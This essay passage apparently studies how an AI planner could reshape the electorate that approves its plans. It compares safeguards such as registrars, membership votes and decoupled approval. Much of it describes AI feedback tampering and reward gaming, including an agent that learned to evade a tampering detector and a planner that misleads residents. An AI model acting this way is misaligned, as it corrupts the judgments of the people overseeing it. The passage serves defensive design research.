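The town could instead hold a separate vote of current residents whenever anyone proposes to add or expel a voter. If expulsion needs only a bare majority but plans need 60%, 51 supporters of a plan in a town of 100 voters can expel 15 opponents and make up exactly 60% of the remaining 85. South Africa's government used a similar gap between thresholds when it enlarged the Senate by ordinary majorities. If expulsion also needs 60%, the supporters can't expel anyone by themselves until they have enough votes to approve the plan directly.

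Majority expulsion is dangerous even without a planner. Suppose the residents share a fixed yearly income equally, so that each gains when there are fewer of them. Any 51 of the 100 can expel the other 49 and nearly double their shares. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same, and so on:

$$100 \to 51 \to 26 \to 14 \to 8 \to 5 \to 3 \to 2$$

Most of those who voted for the first expulsion would later lose their own places. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyzes what happens when members foresee this and can't make binding promises to each other. In one case, all members have nearly equal power but no two have exactly the same amount, so the stronger of any two could expel the weaker.

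A group of three is then safe. Two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, so she refuses. Groups of four, five and six aren't safe, because three members can expel the rest and then trust each other. In a group of seven, at least four would have to act together, and no group of four, five or six is safe, so somebody always has a reason to refuse. The safe sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on, each one less than a power of two. In a group of 100, 63 members expel the other 37, and the expulsions stop there.

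If votes are exactly equal and a tie blocks expulsion, a pair is safe too, and the same reasoning gives safe group sizes of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Either way, foresight lets most residents keep their votes, but more than a third still lose them. Foresight might also do little to restrain a planner's supporters. They want the road, not a larger share of the income, so they have less reason to fear that their allies will turn on them. And if the planner controls who can propose an expulsion, it can promise its supporters that they are safe.

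Voting on new members brings its own complications, because each new member then votes on later candidates. Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998), in *Voting for Voters*, modelled a society that admits members over a fixed number of rounds. Each member has friends and enemies among the candidates, and gains one point per round for every friend in the society and loses slightly more than one for every enemy. A single vote admits a candidate, and nobody leaves. With one round, members can simply vote for their friends, but with several, they may do better by delaying a friend's admission or even admitting an enemy.

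In the helpful-enemy example, a lone founder has four rounds and five friends. Each friend has one friend of his own, and the founder dislikes all five of these "followers". The followers all like Dora, and Dora likes Ed. The founder and the founder's friends dislike both Dora and Ed.

If the founder admits only the five friends in the first round, they admit the followers in the second. The friends are willing to do this because the followers will wait until the last round to admit Dora, so that she can't bring in Ed. If the founder also admits Ed at the start, the followers have no reason to delay admitting Dora. The five friends don't want Dora, so they wait until the last round to admit the followers. Leaving out the small extra penalty for enemies, the founder ends with 11 points instead of 4. Waiting a round before admitting the friends would give 10.

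Real towns never admit a resident on a single vote, so the model's numbers don't apply to them. But the model does show that members may vote to admit someone more because of how she will vote, or whom she will deter, than because she deserves a vote. These complications disappear when friendship is transitive, meaning that a friend's friends are always one's own friends. Barberà and colleagues show that members can then safely admit all their friends at once. Friendship among copies of one digital supporter would probably be transitive, which would make them unusually easy for the planner's side to admit.

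Membership votes don't cover residents who accept a grant and choose to leave, and the town could hardly require a vote before someone moves. These votes also let existing members keep others out, as men long did with women.

### A registrar or court outside the planner's reach

Many of these rules need someone to keep the list, make the forecast or decide whether a departure was voluntary. The town could appoint a registrar who keeps the electoral roll, runs every poll, and can postpone a vote until she has certified who may take part. The planner then can't redraw the boundary or choose whom to poll, and any residents it invents have to pass her identity checks. If 25 opponents leave shortly before the vote, she can ask them why, but she doesn't need to rely on their answers if she can also rerun the planner with the baseline population's votes.

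However, an opponent of the road is now one of 55, while there is only one registrar, so a planner that would have needed 25 people to leave may need to influence only her or the people who appoint her. Baum notes that an AI system may rely on software to recognise who has standing, and that people can feed such software misleading inputs. A registrar who used an AI tool to check thousands of addresses could be misled in the same way.

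South Africa's government got the result it wanted by adding judges to its highest court, so the registrar should answer to someone neither the planner nor its owner can appoint. The registrar also has to decide before the vote, which makes delay the main drawback.

### Feedback gathered independently of the action taken

Developers can also try to keep a system from learning to reshape its judges. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can tamper with the feedback they learn from. In ordinary training, an agent acts and then receives a rating of that action. If the action corrupts the rating, the agent learns that the action was good.

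One remedy is to have a person rate every action before the agent takes it, but that would make training very slow. In *decoupled approval*, the agent instead draws two actions independently from its current strategy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. If the first action tampers with the rating, it affects the rating of an action that was chosen independently of it.

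Suppose the honest rating of the reviewed action *k* is δ(*k*), and tampering adds an amount *c*. The agent adjusts its strategy π in proportion to the rating, in the direction ∇log π(*k*), which makes *k* more likely. Because *c* and *k* are independent, the average adjustment splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

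The last factor is always zero, so on average the tampering has no effect on what the agent learns.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D building where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor recorded the feedback, so the agents could change the record by pushing the blocks.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average reward earned honestly |
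|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two versions) | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The better decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from disturbing them. Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because the approval-based agents looked only one step ahead and didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks.

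The detector caught nearly every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A planner that trained against the registrar's checks might learn to arrange departures just as gradually.

Decoupling fits the town less well than the apple room because the proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Sending away the road's opponents raises approval of the road by 15 points but may not change approval of a clinic. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that the method still works if the agent rarely takes them.

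For example, suppose a planner in training carries out the road plan, including the grants, in one trial out of 100, and the town returns to its original state after each trial. The plan's average rating rises only from 45% to 45.15%, whereas ordinary training would give it 60%. But the increase is larger if the planner chooses the plan more often. A real town also doesn't return to its original state, so once the opponents have left, the road gets 60% in every later poll.

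The method also assumes that people can accurately judge plans that nobody carries out. Like context swapping, it doesn't stop a planner that reads the rule and works out how to reshape the electorate. The closest equivalent for a live vote is to have residents vote on the whole plan, including the grants, before the planner carries out any part of it. The road then gets its original 45%. The planner could try to evade this by presenting the grants as a separate housing scheme a year earlier, so somebody would have to decide which projects belong together.

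### Limits that no approval can waive

Some protections could apply regardless of the vote's outcome. For example, the town could forbid the planner from killing, threatening or silencing anyone, or from basing grants on how it predicts people will vote.

The last of these limits would stop the planner from picking out 25 opponents, but not from offering grants to everyone in a district where few people approve. The town could go further and ban anything that affects who lives there, but that would rule out most housing, schools and roads.

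A limit that no one can waive applies even when everyone wants an exception. If a street floods every winter, all 100 residents might want the planner to help the street's households move before a vote on a flood wall, but a strict ban would forbid this.

Baum's hybrid, which puts welfare ahead of collective choice, is more flexible. It would rule out killing opponents even if the survivors unanimously approved, but it might well permit the grants. Suppose the 25 people who leave gain 1 unit of welfare each, the road's 45 supporters gain 2 each, and the 30 remaining opponents lose 2 each. Total welfare rises by 55, so the welfare test gives no reason to overrule the vote.

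Designers could also manipulate the hybrid, since whoever sets the welfare scale could decide how much the 30 opponents' loss counts for.

### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose five constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve a person's life:

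- **Inner coherence.** The system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** She should not regret the outcome when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under the baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
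- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

For bounded influence, they compare a person's expected preferences at each time *t* with the system, θ<sub>t</sub>, and under the baseline, θ<sub>t</sub><sup>0</sup>. The distances *d* between the two must stay within a total budget *B*:

$$\sum_{t} d\big(\theta_t,\theta_t^{0}\big) \le B$$

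A second limit caps the distance at any one time.

Like the constrained real-time objective, the budget doesn't restrict reshaping unless designers apply it to the town's combined opinion. The 25 departures move that opinion by 15 percentage points, so a budget of 5 points would block them. But it would also stop the planner from winning over 15 opponents by honestly describing its new noise barriers.

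Inner coherence might restrict the grants directly. If a resident is in debt but cares most about living near her parents, a large payment to leave sets her immediate need for money against that lasting commitment. When the planner is unsure what people want, empowerment gives it a reason to prefer building a road over building a reservoir, since flooding the valley would leave people fewer options.

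Reflective endorsement is easier to get around, because Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the preferences the person has at the end. A planner that made her love the road would satisfy it, just as the AI that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist satisfied Bob as he was at the end. The bounded-influence limit has to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran leave the budgets, the baseline and the measure of distance for others to choose, and say the problems get harder when many people influence one another. They also think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, so a planner for a whole town would face some of the strictest.

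Their model separates what the AI does from how people encounter it, such as how options are framed and questions are asked. This distinction would help with any of these rules. Designers and institutions set how people encounter what the AI does, so in the town, the registrar should write the ballot even if the planner writes the plan.

### Blocking reshaping leaves persuasion

| Rule | Removing opponents | Adding supporters | Choosing whom to ask | Persuading | Main cost |
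|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, with missing people counted as refusing | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Leaves open | Excludes newcomers and wears out |
| Baseline population | Blocks if the forecast is right | Blocks if the forecast is right | Blocks | Leaves open | Needs a trusted forecast |
| Old and new members must both approve | Blocks if the old members reject the plan and those who leave still object | Blocks if the old members reject the plan | Blocks | Leaves open | Stops more plans |
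| Members vote on entry and expulsion | Blocks expulsion, but not paid departures | Blocks if the threshold is high enough | Leaves open | Leaves open | Lets insiders keep others out |
| Independent registrar | Depends on what she can detect | Stops fake residents, and others if she can refuse them | Blocks | Leaves open | Delay, and a single person to influence |
| Decoupled approval | Weakens the incentive in training | Weakens the incentive in training | Depends on who picks the raters | Weakens the incentive in training | People must judge plans that nobody carries out |
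| Limits that no approval can waive | Blocks only the methods they name | Blocks only the methods they name | Blocks only the methods they name | Blocks only the methods they name | Bind people even when all agree |
| Limits on changing people | Leave most of it open unless they cover the whole town | Leave open unless they cover the whole town | Leave open | Restrict | May block honest argument |

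The rules that do most to block reshaping do not restrict persuasion, and they can make it more attractive. In the earlier example, plan B already passes and is worth 60 to the planner, while plan A is worth 62.50 after 25 departures. Suppose persuading 15 opponents instead would leave A worth 61. A planner that can do either will move the 25 people out. If a fixed list makes departures useless, it will persuade the 15 opponents, because 61 is still more than 60.

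This may be an improvement, because a planner that has to change minds might do so by explaining the plan better, and residents who hear a good argument can still say no. But the planner gains the same approvals if it misleads them. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that has promised to help Alice eat healthily. It learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her health worries than when it keeps encouraging good habits, so it soothes her worries instead. A planner could likewise calm residents' fears about fumes without reducing the fumes.

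Recording the residents' opinions along with their names would also close this route, but nobody can record an opinion about a plan that doesn't exist yet. Carroll and colleagues found none of the eight objectives they compared satisfactory, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem in theory.

As with reshaping, the planner loses its incentive to persuade if it finds a good enough plan that residents already approve. Here, a plan worth 62 would be good enough, as long as the fixed list was in place.
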